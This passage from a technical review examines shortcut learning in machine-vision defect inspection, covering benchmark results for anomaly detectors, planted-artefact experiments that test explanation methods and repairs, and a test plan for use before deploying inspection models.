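F1 also does not show which kind of error increased. Heckler-Kram and colleagues warn mainly of false rejects when lamps age or stray light falls on a part. False rejects are expensive, but the factory notices them, whereas a rise in missed defects could go unnoticed for months.

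A small drop in performance under changed lighting on MVTec AD 2 is only weak reassurance for a factory that trains a defect classifier. The benchmark measures how well a detector works in unfamiliar light, but a classifier can also misjudge products under a lamp it was trained on if most of its defective training examples were photographed under that lamp.

### Engine blades with a new background or camera angle

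The test images in AeBAD, a dataset of aircraft-engine blades, vary in background and camera angle as well as lighting. Baitieva and colleagues tested eight detectors on its 2,159 images and averaged the results over the three kinds of change. The table gives results for five of the eight.

| Detector | ROC area, familiar | ROC area, changed | AU-PRO, familiar | AU-PRO, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
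| MMR | 84.8 | 81.8 | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| Reverse distillation | 80.7 | 77.0 | 89.2 | 86.9 |
| GLASS | 72.7 | 55.6 | 86.5 | 81.6 |
| PatchCore | 71.9 | 70.3 | 83.2 | 82.1 |
| MSFlow | 62.2 | 50.7 | 70.0 | 36.9 |

MMR, the best of the eight under both conditions, learns by restoring hidden parts of an image's features. MMR and AeBAD come from the same team, so MMR's lead on AeBAD may not carry over to other products. The averages do not show how much of each drop came from the lighting.

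GLASS lost 17 points in telling defective blades from good ones but only 5 in locating the defects. It may have still marked the defects while also giving high anomaly scores to small areas of the new background. One such area can cause a good blade to be rejected, but it hardly changes AU-PRO, the localization score, which allows for some wrongly marked pixels. If this explanation is right, removing the background from the images would help GLASS more than better training on blades.

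Baitieva and colleagues also used software to alter test images from three other datasets. Each image received one or two random changes, such as blur, noise, shadows or a brightness between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original. PatchCore fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, MMR from 91.2% to 65.2% and reverse distillation from 90.7% to 48.6%, slightly below chance. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that PatchCore did best because it does not use the first layer of its encoder, which they suspect makes other detectors sensitive to such changes.

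These drops are much larger than those on the blades, but the two tests aren't comparable. The software changes were severe and differed from image to image, so a good part with a heavy shadow was compared with a defective part that had only slight blur. In a factory, by contrast, an ageing lamp affects all parts alike.

### Detectors on factory images

In the main part of the Valeo and Intel study, Baitieva and colleagues retrained eight detectors that do well on MVTec AD, including GLASS, which scores above 99.9% on it. They used VAD, a set of 5,000 images of a piezoelectric component from a real production line, with more than 20 types of defect. Besides the area under the ROC curve, they used a measure from industry, the share of good parts a detector passes when its threshold lets through 2% of the defective ones.

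| Detector | Area under the ROC curve | Good parts passed at a 2% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 88.0% | 16.5% |
| MMR | 87.6% | 27.6% |
| MSFlow | 84.4% | 26.6% |
| GLASS | 79.2% | 10.3% |
| SimpleNet | 69.7% | 5.3% |

Even with MMR, people would have to re-inspect 72 of every 100 good parts. With PatchCore, which has the largest area under the curve, they would have to re-inspect 84. The area averages over all thresholds, including many that no factory could accept, so it is a poor guide to how much work a detector would save.

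In the study's other results, detectors do not consistently score worse on real-world defects than on laboratory ones. GLASS averages 86.5% on five datasets with real-world defects and 87.9% on three with laboratory defects, while PatchCore does better on the real-world defects, averaging 91.6% against 88.6%. MVTec AD is unusually easy, and researchers have spent years refining detectors on it. VAD is hard partly because its defects include misplaced wires and solder, which a detector can recognise only if it has learned how the parts should be arranged.

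Image size also explains some of the poor results. The researchers shrank all images to 256 by 256 pixels for the main comparison. At 512 by 512 pixels, the share of good parts that PatchCore passed at a 2% miss rate rose from 40.9% to 60.0%, averaged over three datasets, including VAD.

The low scores on VAD show that the ranking of detectors on MVTec AD is a poor basis for choosing a detector for another product. They are not evidence that a detector failed after a change or relied on an artefact, because Baitieva and colleagues retrained every detector on each dataset.

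Krassnig and Gruber introduce ISP-AD, a dataset from a factory that prints coloured designs on plastic foil. It has 312,674 images of good samples and 246,375 of defective ones, taken with three optical set-ups. The defects are small and faint, and the designs vary within permitted limits. The researchers test detectors at image and pixel level, but they don't control the variation, which comes from production. A low score could therefore come from the faint defects, the varied designs or the imperfect imaging.

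Of ISP-AD's defective images, 711 show real defects and 245,664 show artificial ones added by software. A defect classifier trained on the artificial images could learn to recognise traces of the software instead of damage. Krassnig and Gruber found that adding even a few real defects to the training images improved detection, especially of small and faint defects. The network may have relied on such traces before, or the artificial defects may not have covered the full range of real ones.

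### Parcels at Amazon

In Amazon's Kaputt dataset, released in 2025, side walls and LED panels keep the lighting constant, but almost everything else varies. Höfer, Henning and colleagues, in *Kaputt*, describe 238,421 images of 48,376 retail items, each lying in a tray under an overhead camera. The items lie in random positions, and their packaging changes. A detector gets at most three reference pictures of each item, and some of those show it from the other side.

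On the Kaputt dataset, PatchCore reached an area under the ROC curve of only 54.7%, barely above chance. Anomaly detectors reacted to new poses, background noise and differences in packaging. CLIP scored 56.1% and sometimes seemed to treat printed text on an item as a sign of damage. These scores date from the dataset's launch, and the general-purpose models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better. The 2026 VAND challenge used an extended version of the dataset, Kaputt 2, for its retail track.

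Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled defects did far better. The best reached 94.3% on items absent from its training images, so it cannot have succeeded by memorising them. It still struggled with designs that look like damage, such as a printed picture of a hole. When only 1% of the training images showed defects, which is closer to ordinary operation, the score fell to 74.4%.

A smaller share of the best classifier's alarms would also be correct in daily use, where damaged items are rarer than in the test set. When it wrongly flags 1% of the undamaged items, it catches 59% of the damaged ones. In the test set, where almost a third of the items are damaged, about 96% of its alarms would be correct. If 1 in 100 items were damaged, only about 37% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. Amazon also found some of its defective items by using an earlier classifier to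 select candidates, so the dataset may contain too few of the defects that such classifiers miss.

Kaputt is good evidence that detectors respond to irrelevant features in realistic images, but it cannot show how much each feature matters, because pose, packaging and the item itself change together from picture to picture. Separating their effects would require photographs of one undamaged item in many poses, and of the same item in one pose with several kinds of packaging.

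### Failures after installation

There are very few public, documented cases of an installed inspection system failing after a change of lamp, camera or supplier. The closest examples in the preceding sections are the melt-pool monitor that classified every image as abnormal on another printer, and the forum report of anomaly scores that differed between development and the device. The first was a deliberate transfer to new equipment, and the second was a software mismatch that the user noticed.

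Companies have several reasons not to publish. Baitieva and colleagues mention commercial sensitivity as an obstacle to collecting images of defective products, and Krassnig and Gruber mention compliance rules that apply to the product. A report of a failed inspection system would be even more sensitive, since customers would learn that defective parts may have reached them. Engineers who solve the problem by replacing a lamp also have little reason to write a paper about it. And if the system passes defective parts, people may not connect later complaints with the new camera.

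The lack of published cases therefore doesn't show whether such failures are rare or common, and any figure for how often installed systems fail in this way would be a guess.

A published case of a model performing worse after a camera change would not necessarily reveal a shortcut. When a plant installs a new camera, technicians usually adjust the focus and exposure too, and the mix of products may change in the same week. Reinstalling the old camera and photographing the same parts with both would show whether the camera caused the drop in performance. Only further tests would show whether the model had linked the old camera's images with defects or had simply not been trained on images like the new ones.

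### The tank detector that learned the weather

Instead of citing documented failures, people often tell a story about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network classified every test picture correctly but failed in the field. Somebody eventually noticed that all the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

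The story is an unverified legend. Versions differ on the country, the decade and which pictures were sunny, and none includes a dataset, a network or a record of the test. It is plausible, because a team that photographs good parts in one session and damaged ones in another creates the same kind of link. But that doesn't show that it happened, and the story can't be used to estimate how often inspection models fail this way. The sugar beet classifier is a better example to cite because its developers documented both the cue and its effect.

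## Experiments with planted artefacts: which detection methods and repairs work

Researchers who find a suspicious heat map can rarely confirm what it means, because nobody knows for certain what the model relied on. Planting an artefact removes most of that uncertainty. Researchers add a mark to the training images of one class, train a model and check that it relies on the mark. They can then test whether a detection method finds the mark, or whether a repair makes the model ignore it.

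### Planting a shortcut and checking that it took

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three artefacts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on an artefact, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to the marked class. The network's score was the proportion that then switched to that class, so 180 out of 200 would give 0.90. They treated a network as relying on the artefact if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

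The network that does not rely on the tag serves as a control. A detection method that flags both networks equally is useless, even if it produces a convincing picture of the tag.

Photographs may also contain artefacts that nobody planted, so when a detection method reports something unexpected, it may be a false alarm or a real flaw. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, avoided this ambiguity by generating simple images of coloured shapes. They planted failures instead of artefacts, by mislabelling the training images in chosen groups, such as all images with both a square and a circle. The networks were about 99% accurate outside these groups and almost always wrong inside them. Because the researchers knew every failure, they could calculate the share of failures that a method missed and also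 the share of its reports that were false, which is impossible to calculate for ordinary photographs.

### Can explanations reveal an artefact that nobody suspects?

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of gradient-based heat map. They scored each map on its visual similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the artefact. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

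| What they compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged images, network that relies on the tag, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged images, sound network, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged images, one network's maps against the other's | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the image contained one, even for the network that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the sound network's input-gradient map matched the ideal map better (0.76) than the map from the network that relied on the tag (0.71). An engineer who sees a bright patch on a printed label therefore can't conclude that the network relies on the label.

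The last row represents the case of an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. The two networks' maps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, but an engineer has only one network and nothing to compare it with. A difference between maps also would not point to a tag that isn't in the picture. Background blur was harder to detect than the tag, as the heat maps did not reliably reveal it even when the researchers tested for it.

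Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits. Concept activation measures how sensitive a network is to a concept, which the user defines with example images. When the researchers supplied the tag and the stripes as concepts, it detected both with fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It detected the blur less well. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It listed images with the artefact only if the test image also contained it.

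The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For the network that relied on an artefact, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. It was 3, the midpoint of the scale, among those who saw any of the three kinds of explanation but had no warning about artefacts. When the researchers warned people about possible artefacts, only concept activation brought the median down to 2.

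All these explanation methods date from 2018 or earlier. Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) soon disputed the conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They argue that existing ways of evaluating explanations have serious weaknesses and that some explanations may help detect unknown spurious correlations. They call for new techniques that make better use of the information in explanations. The two positions are compatible, because a heat map can contain traces of a shortcut that a person looking at it would miss.

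### Sorting heat maps into groups

Spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for such traces by comparing thousands of heat maps at once. It works in five steps:

1. Compute a heat map for every image in a class, usually with relevance propagation.
2. Compare each map with those most like it. For maps *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, the similarity is exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. With σ = 1, maps at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and maps at a distance of 3 have 0.01. Pairs that are not close neighbours get zero.
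3. Treat the similarities as links between the maps and calculate a few coordinates for each map, so that strongly linked maps end up close together. The coordinates are the first eigenvectors of the matrix *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*, where *S* contains the similarities and *D* each map's total similarity. If two sets of maps have no links between them, each set shrinks to a single point.
4. Divide the points into clusters, with an algorithm or by eye.
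5. Look at the images in each cluster and decide whether the network had a valid reason for its verdict.

In a simple demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros in a training set were red and all the remaining digits were white. The heat maps of the zeros formed two clusters, one for images that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

Only the last step requires judgement about the product, and nobody has to name the artefact beforehand. The maps can also come from a deep layer of the network, where features that overlap in the picture may be separate. In principle, the method could therefore find a colour cast that covers the whole part, which an ordinary heat map cannot show.

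### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested this method and several repairs on five datasets. For four of them, they selected 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, so that an artefact almost always agreed with the label. In the symmetric version, 10 of the 500 class A images and 490 of the 500 class B images had the artefact. In the asymmetric version, half of the class A images had it, but only 10 of the 500 class B images did. They left the fifth dataset, a set of microscope images called Follicles, unchanged because its artefact occurs naturally.

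A group here is all images with the same label and the same artefact state, so each dataset has four groups. The table shows each network's ordinary accuracy on validation images and its average accuracy over the four groups on test images. Where there are two versions, the table uses the symmetric one.

| Dataset | Property to judge | Artefact | Validation accuracy | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
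| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person is blond | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast of each hospital's images | 99.0% | 55.3% |
| Follicles | Number of cell layers | Size of the follicle | 89.3% | 72.5% |

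The Camelyon17 experiment is the most similar to a factory with two production lines. The network was almost perfect on validation images that had the same link between hospital and disease as the training images, but barely better than guessing on images without it.

Clustering consistently recovered accurate groups only on Squares. In the symmetric version, it reproduced the four groups almost exactly, with 490, 10, 11 and 489 images. On CelebA Smiling, it put 30 images in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 6 of them belonged there. It produced no usable groups on the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling or on either version of CelebA Blond, and gave partial results on Camelyon17 and Follicles.

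Delzer and Bender offer several reasons. The background in Squares is simple and fills most of the picture. The watermark is small, appeared in every face image at varying strength, and blends into the scene when faint. Gender is a combination of many features. The exceptions were also very rare, and ten varied faces may not produce similar heat maps.

On Camelyon17, the researchers could not find the groups defined by colour cast because a different artefact dominated the clustering. A few images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture, and in the symmetric version all of them happened to belong to the healthy class. Their heat maps were so distinctive that the clusters separated images with the bar from those without it. The method did detect a cue that predicted the label, but it missed the colour cast, which affected nearly all the images. Similarly, the heat maps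 for CelebA Blond often formed clusters by background colour.

The successes also took work that would be hard to repeat in a factory. Clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew the boundaries by eye on two-dimensional plots. They tried many settings, and the best layer varied by dataset. It was a middle layer for Squares and one of the last layers for most of the others. The researchers knew which artefact they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge would have got the same results.

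### Looking for the artefact in the data or during training

Another method searches the images themselves for features that predict the label. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compress each image into 10 or 32 numbers and rebuild the image from them. Training encourages each number to represent a separate property, such as brightness or position.

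They measured how far apart each number's values lay in different classes, and trained a linear classifier on all the numbers to see which had the largest weights. A person then reviewed the highest-ranked numbers by watching the rebuilt image change as one number went from its lowest value to its highest. In all six datasets tested, one of which contained audio, a number that represented a shortcut feature ranked among the top three on both measures.

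One quality-inspection dataset shows good lemons, bad lemons and empty backgrounds. When the numbers were ranked by distance between classes, the top one controlled the zoom. Bad lemons tended to appear in close-ups and good ones in more distant shots. Nobody had planted this artefact, and the researchers believe they were the first to notice it. Heat maps of an ordinary classifier highlighted brown patches on bad lemons and the background of good ones, which suggests the same problem but doesn't identify zoom as the cause.

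As with other dataset audits, the result does not show that an inspection model uses the zoom. A single number can also mix two properties, as on chest X-rays, where the patient's position and the appearance of the lungs changed together. The network probably can't capture fine traces such as sensor noise, because it works on images of 128 by 128 pixels and stores each one in only a few numbers. Because all six datasets contained a shortcut feature, the experiment also doesn't show how often a reviewer would raise a false alarm on clean data.

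Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, tried to detect the shortcut during training. They added a white patch to the corner of every image of an even handwritten digit and trained a model to separate even digits from odd ones. As training went on, they estimated how much information the model's internal representation retained about the image. This amount rose at first and then fell sharply, and the error on clean test images began to grow at about the same point. A possible explanation for the fall is that the model could discard information about the digit because the patch was enough to classify the image.

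When only 80% to 90% of the even digits had the patch, the amount of information no longer fell much, although the model still seemed to generalise less well. Most factory artefacts match the label only part of the time, so a fall in information is least useful for detecting them. The estimate also applies only to idealised, infinitely wide networks.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

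In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) compared types of network by planting a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels at a different position for each class. After training the networks, they measured how much accuracy differed between test images with and without the patch. The difference was smallest for convolutional networks, larger for multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit receives input from the whole image, and largest for vision transformers with positional encodings.

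A vision transformer divides an image into tiles, and positional encodings record where each tile was. Without these encodings, the transformers did almost as well as the convolutional networks. According to the paper's abstract, transformers without positional encodings are the most vulnerable, but this contradicts the paper's results and conclusion.

Suhail and colleagues' proposed explanation suggests that the ranking is specific to this artefact. The patch looked the same in every class, so only its position was informative, which suits a network that receives positions directly. A blue cast or a blurred background has no position, so the order might be different. Higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, also led to greater reliance on the patch. An engineer who compares two types of network should therefore tune the learning rate of each before attributing a difference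 to the design.

### Reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a few images in which the artefact and the label disagree have little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group reweighting, gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. It requires the label and the state of the artefact for every training and validation image.

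Last-layer retraining assumes that the network has already learned to detect the defect but gives it too little weight. The engineer freezes all the earlier layers and retrains the last one on equal numbers of images from each group. In the linear case from the theory section, this means keeping both measurements and refitting their weights, 1 and 4, on data where the artefact is unrelated to the label. The artefact's weight would then fall to about zero.

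Delzer and Bender compared these two repairs with three that draw on explanation methods:

- **Projection** finds the direction in the network's internal representation that separates images with the artefact from images without it. It then sets every image to the same value along that direction.
- **A sensitivity penalty** retrains the network so that its output changes less along that direction. It resembles the penalty applied to the sugar beet classifier but does not require an outline of the background.
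- **Counterfactual distillation** uses an image generator to alter each picture slightly until the network changes its verdict. A teacher then looks at the altered picture. If the generator has only darkened the background and the part is still good, the picture joins the training set with the label "good".

The table shows the average gain in group accuracy, in percentage points. The nine cases are two versions each of four datasets, plus Follicles. In five of them, clustering produced groups good enough to replace the true ones.

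| Repair | True groups, nine cases | True groups, five cases | Groups from clustering, five cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 4.2 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Group reweighting | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Projection | 10.6 | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| Sensitivity penalty | 14.3 | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| Counterfactual distillation (needs no groups) | 19.4 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

Counterfactual distillation, which Bender helped develop, did best, but the comparison favoured it because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other repairs did not have. In a factory the teacher would be an inspector, who would need about five and a half hours to judge four altered pictures for each of 1,000 images, at five seconds per picture. The method also needed the most computing, and it did not improve the group average on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17.

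Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender reused training images to give every repair the same data, while the method's developers recommend images that the network has not seen. In most cases there were only eight images per group, and the network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On Follicles, with 93 images per group, the group average rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. Last-layer retraining also needs the least computation, usually only a few passes through a small set of images. Group reweighting often took several hundred passes, though never more than two hours on these small datasets.

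With so few counterexamples, even choosing a repair's settings is unreliable. The validation sets had only two images in each of the smallest groups, so a network could only score 0%, 50% or 100% on such a group. A repaired network that is right 70% of the time would have a 49% chance of scoring 100%, a 42% chance of scoring 50% and a 9% chance of scoring 0%. Delzer and Bender also trained only one starting network for each case, so small differences between repairs may be due to chance.

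### Swapping backgrounds

Neither reweighting nor last-layer retraining can work if there are no counterexamples at all, for instance because every good part was photographed on the line and every defective one on a bench. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, create the missing combinations artificially:

1. Divide a few hundred images into a grid, usually of 16 by 16 patches, and mark which patches contain the object.
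2. Train a small network on them to separate object from background in all the other images.
3. Cut out each object and fill the hole with plausible background.
4. Paste the objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds, varying their size, position and rotation, and train the classifier on the results.

The test used Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water and land. Of its 4,795 training images, 240 are counterexamples, such as a landbird on water. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, with and without these 240 images in training.

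| Method | Extra information needed | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group reweighting | Group of every image | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | A set with balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| An earlier augmentation method, by Chang and colleagues | Exact outline of every object | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | Rough outlines of 287 objects | Above 92.7% | 92.2% |

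With counterexamples, last-layer retraining came close to background swapping and did much better than in Delzer and Bender's study. Without them, it did worse than no repair. General-purpose augmentation, which blends images and shifts their colours, lowered worst-group accuracy without counterexamples from 33.4% to 15.9%.

The gain from swapping depends on the dataset. On computer-generated pictures of vehicles, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. On the easiest of six dog-breed tests, it did not improve (89.1% before, 88.9% after), because some training images already broke the link between breed and background.

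Filling the hole with the average colour of the image worked almost as well as using an image generator. The outlines mattered more than the filling. Results fell sharply when the outlines included only patches that lay entirely within the bird, probably because pieces of the bird then stayed in the background and still predicted the label. Slightly oversized outlines did little harm, and for parts with chipped edges they would also keep the chip with the part.

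In a factory, swapping backgrounds could remove reliance on a tray, a bench or a conveyor belt, but not on an artefact on the part itself, such as an inspector's tag, a printer's surface texture or the colour of the lamp. It also doesn't apply to close-ups of steel or fabric, which have no background. Roder and Schweighofer warn that ready-made segmentation models may work poorly on industrial images, in which case somebody has to label the few hundred examples.

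### Heat maps as training targets on factory parts

The sugar beet researchers used a biologist's knowledge to tell the network where not to look. *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* also steers a classifier's heat maps, this time on real factory images, but takes its "knowledge" from another network instead of an expert. The first network is trained on images labelled only as good or defective, and its heat maps are turned into rough defect outlines. A second network then learns to classify the images and reproduce those outlines. The outline term makes up nearly all of the loss at the start of training, and its share falls steadily to zero.

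The method requires no extra labelling and adds almost no overhead to inspection, but the size of its benefit is unclear because the paper's own comparisons give different results. On KolektorSDD2, a set of 3,335 images of a factory product, the main comparison gives an average precision (a summary of precision over all levels of recall) of 93.94% without any hand-drawn outlines. Another comparison gives 68.91% without outlines and reaches 93.94% only with all 246. For KolektorSDD, which shows electrical commutators, the corresponding figures without outlines are 100% and 84.76%.

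The researchers did not plant an artefact or test on images in which a suspected cue had changed, so a higher score does not show that the second network relies less on shortcuts. The second network could inherit a shortcut from the first. An inspector could prevent this by checking the outlines before the second round of training, but that would require the labelling that the method is meant to avoid.

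### How closely planted artefacts resemble real ones

Most planted artefacts are easy to describe, such as a white patch, a hospital tag or a bright background. A factory artefact may combine a slightly warmer lamp, a softer lens and a different file format, none of which stands out alone. Detection rates are therefore probably higher for planted artefacts than they would be for factory ones. The reproducibility study supports this, since clustering became less accurate as the artefacts became more complex.

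For repairs, the experiments can instead understate how well a method would work in a factory. Delzer and Bender gave most repairs only eight counterexamples per group, whereas a factory that knows which artefact to look for could photograph a few hundred defective parts on the production line. The better results of last-layer retraining on Follicles and Waterbirds suggest that these extra images would help. However, in most of the repair experiments, researchers had already identified the artefact. Even the results with groups from clustering depended on researchers knowing what the clusters should look like.

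None of these studies planted an artefact in photographs of manufactured parts under inspection. The lemon images had a natural artefact, and the Kolektor images had no known artefact. The experiments also tested classifiers, while many factories use anomaly detectors. Group reweighting and last-layer retraining need labelled examples of every class, which an anomaly detector's training set does not contain, so these detectors need other repairs, such as the blur filter described earlier.

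## A test plan before deployment

A team needs several tests before it lets a model accept or reject parts, because each test can miss some shortcuts. A model that passes a background test may still rely on a tag on the part, and a good score at a new station may still depend on a cue that every station shares. The tests that need only images and records should come first, because flaws in the data cost least to fix before the team has paid for training runs or machine time.

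The costs in the table are rough estimates for a team with four stations and a few hundred defective parts. Acceptable miss and false alarm rates depend on the harm a missed defect could do, and the team should write them down before it sees any results.

| Step | Cost | Stop the release if | Cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tabulate labels against machine, camera, shift, batch and date | Hours, if the records exist | A camera, lamp or session supplied only one class | Links that appear only in combinations of records |
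| 2. Train a baseline on the records alone | Hours | It clearly beats the same baseline trained on shuffled labels | Anything nobody recorded, such as dust |
| 3. Run a background-only test | A day or two | It clearly beats chance | Artefacts on the part itself |
| 4. Score by grouped split | One training run per group | The worst group exceeds a limit | Cues that all groups share |
| 5. Image the same parts on every station and under every light | Two or three days of handling | Any station or light exceeds a limit | Cues that travel with the part |
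| 6. Mask or transplant defects | A few days | Verdicts do not follow the defect | Cues that move with the pasted patch |
| 7. Review heat maps | A day of an inspector's time | Maps keep highlighting an artefact and a follow-up test confirms its effect | Colour casts, noise and other cues without a location |
| 8. Run silently beside the existing inspection | Weeks or months | The model does worse than the existing inspection at any station | Conditions that do not occur during the run |

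A failure in any of the first three steps means that a good score on a random split is no longer evidence that the model detects defects, though the failure does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. The release should wait until steps 4 to 6 show that the model detects defects, or until new images remove the link.

An anomaly detector trains only on good parts, so the team should check that the training set includes images of good parts from every station and lamp, then compare the scores of good parts between stations. If good parts at one station typically score just below the alarm threshold, a slightly brighter lamp there could cause many false rejects.

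### Records before pixels

The second step may seem redundant after the first, but a table that takes one record at a time can miss a strong link. Suppose two cameras run on two shifts, and 250 images come from each combination:

| Defective images | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 | 225 of 250 | 25 of 250 |
| Camera 2 | 25 of 250 | 225 of 250 |

Half the images from each camera are defective, and so are half from each shift, so separate tables by camera and by shift would look balanced. But a small decision tree given both the camera and the shift correctly predicts whether an image is defective 90% of the time.

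The baseline should use the records for the same training and test images as the inspection model. If the records alone give a score of 90% and the inspection model scores 93%, the 93% is only weak evidence that the model can see a defect. The team should leave out anything an inspector enters after judging the part, such as a rework code. It should also leave out the compressed file size, which depends partly on the part's surface and so may reflect real damage.

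### Collecting images so that the link never forms

The surest way to keep the camera or session from predicting the label is to photograph the same proportion of good and defective parts with every camera and in every session. For each defective part, the team can photograph the next good part from the same machine, at the same station, within a few minutes. Medical researchers choose comparison patients similarly and call them matched controls.

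Matching takes little extra work because good parts are plentiful. In the earlier two-line example, line A supplied 450 defective and 50 good images, and line B supplied the reverse. Discarding images until both classes are equal on each line would leave only 200 of the 1,000. If the team had photographed 400 more good parts on line A and kept only 50 good images from line B, it would still have had 1,000 images, including all 500 defective ones, and the line would not have predicted the label. The extra good parts have to come from the same weeks as the defective ones, because photographing them all in a later month would replace the line cue with a date cue.

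Half the images in a matched dataset show defects, a far higher share than on a real line, so the model's predicted probabilities of a defect will be too high in use. The team should set the decision threshold based on the miss and false alarm rates it can accept, not at 50%.

If the team creates defects by deliberately damaging parts, it can choose half the parts at random to damage and handle the other half in the same way without damaging them. Without the same handling, fingerprints or a slightly different position in the holder could distinguish the defective parts. The team should photograph all the parts in shuffled order, which also protects against cues that nobody thought to record, such as a sensor warming up during the morning.

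Inspectors should photograph each part before anyone marks it. If rejects arrive with stickers on them, putting the same stickers on good parts breaks the link between stickers and rejects more reliably than peeling them off, which may leave a residue. The team should run all images through the same compression and resizing software and keep the originals.

Some links between defects and irrelevant features come from production itself. If one worn press makes nearly all the chipped parts, photographing those parts at other stations breaks the link between chips and the camera, but not the link between chips and the marks the press leaves on the metal. Including good parts from the same press breaks that link, provided the press still makes some.

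### The same parts on two stations

When different stations inspect different parts, a gap in their scores may come from the parts. Photographing the same parts on both stations removes that explanation. Suppose a model judges 200 defective parts on stations A and B:

| | Caught on B | Missed on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught on A | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Missed on A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 181 | 19 | 200 |

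The model detects 97.5% of the defects on A and 90.5% on B. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the gap. It ignores the 184 parts that got the same verdict on both stations, because they favour neither. If the stations were equally good, each of the other 16 would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like 16 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 1, in either direction, is

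*p* = 2 × (1 + 16) / 2¹⁶ = 34 / 65,536 ≈ 0.0005.

The 1 is the number of ways to get 16 to 0, and the 16 is the number of ways to get 15 to 1. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, which is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 11. If the same totals had come from two separate sets of 200 parts, the usual test would have given a *p* of about 0.003, because differences between the parts would have added noise.

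A *p* below 0.05 requires at least six disagreements, and if there are only six, all must point the same way. A small test can therefore miss a serious problem. If 20 parts get identical verdicts on both stations, the data are still compatible with a disagreement rate of almost 14%. A team with five stations has ten pairs to compare and should require a smaller *p*, such as 0.05/10 = 0.005, before blaming a particular station. The result above would still meet that threshold.

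The miss rate at the worst station should decide whether the model is released, not statistical significance alone. With thousands of parts, even a harmless difference between stations becomes statistically significant, while two stations that both miss 10% of defects show no difference.

The test should include good parts as well as defective ones. Testing 200 of each on four stations requires 1,600 placements, which take about nine hours at 20 seconds each. Half the parts should start at station A and half at station B, in case handling adds scratches. To test lighting, the technician leaves the part in its holder and changes only the lamp.

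Before any of this, the team should run the model several times on one unchanged image file. HVM Catapult's *Trustworthy AI adoption* (2026), a collection of case studies from a UK network of manufacturing research centres, describes a model that estimates the thickness of battery electrodes from ultrasound. When it was given identical inputs, the standard deviation of its estimates was about as large as their average. The evaluators suspected a software fault, such as a random component that should have been turned off after training. In a paired test, the results of a model like that would differ for reasons unrelated to the stations.

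If B really is worse, an inspector should look at B's images of the 15 parts that the model caught only on A. If the defects are invisible in those images, station B needs a better camera or lamp. If they are visible, engineers can swap one component at a time between the stations and repeat the test on all 200 parts after each swap. Repeating it on only the 15 would be misleading, because the model missed some of them by chance and would catch those on a second try without any repair to the station.

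Retraining with the same proportion of defective parts from each station helps show whether the original model had learned to expect good parts from station B.

### How many defective parts

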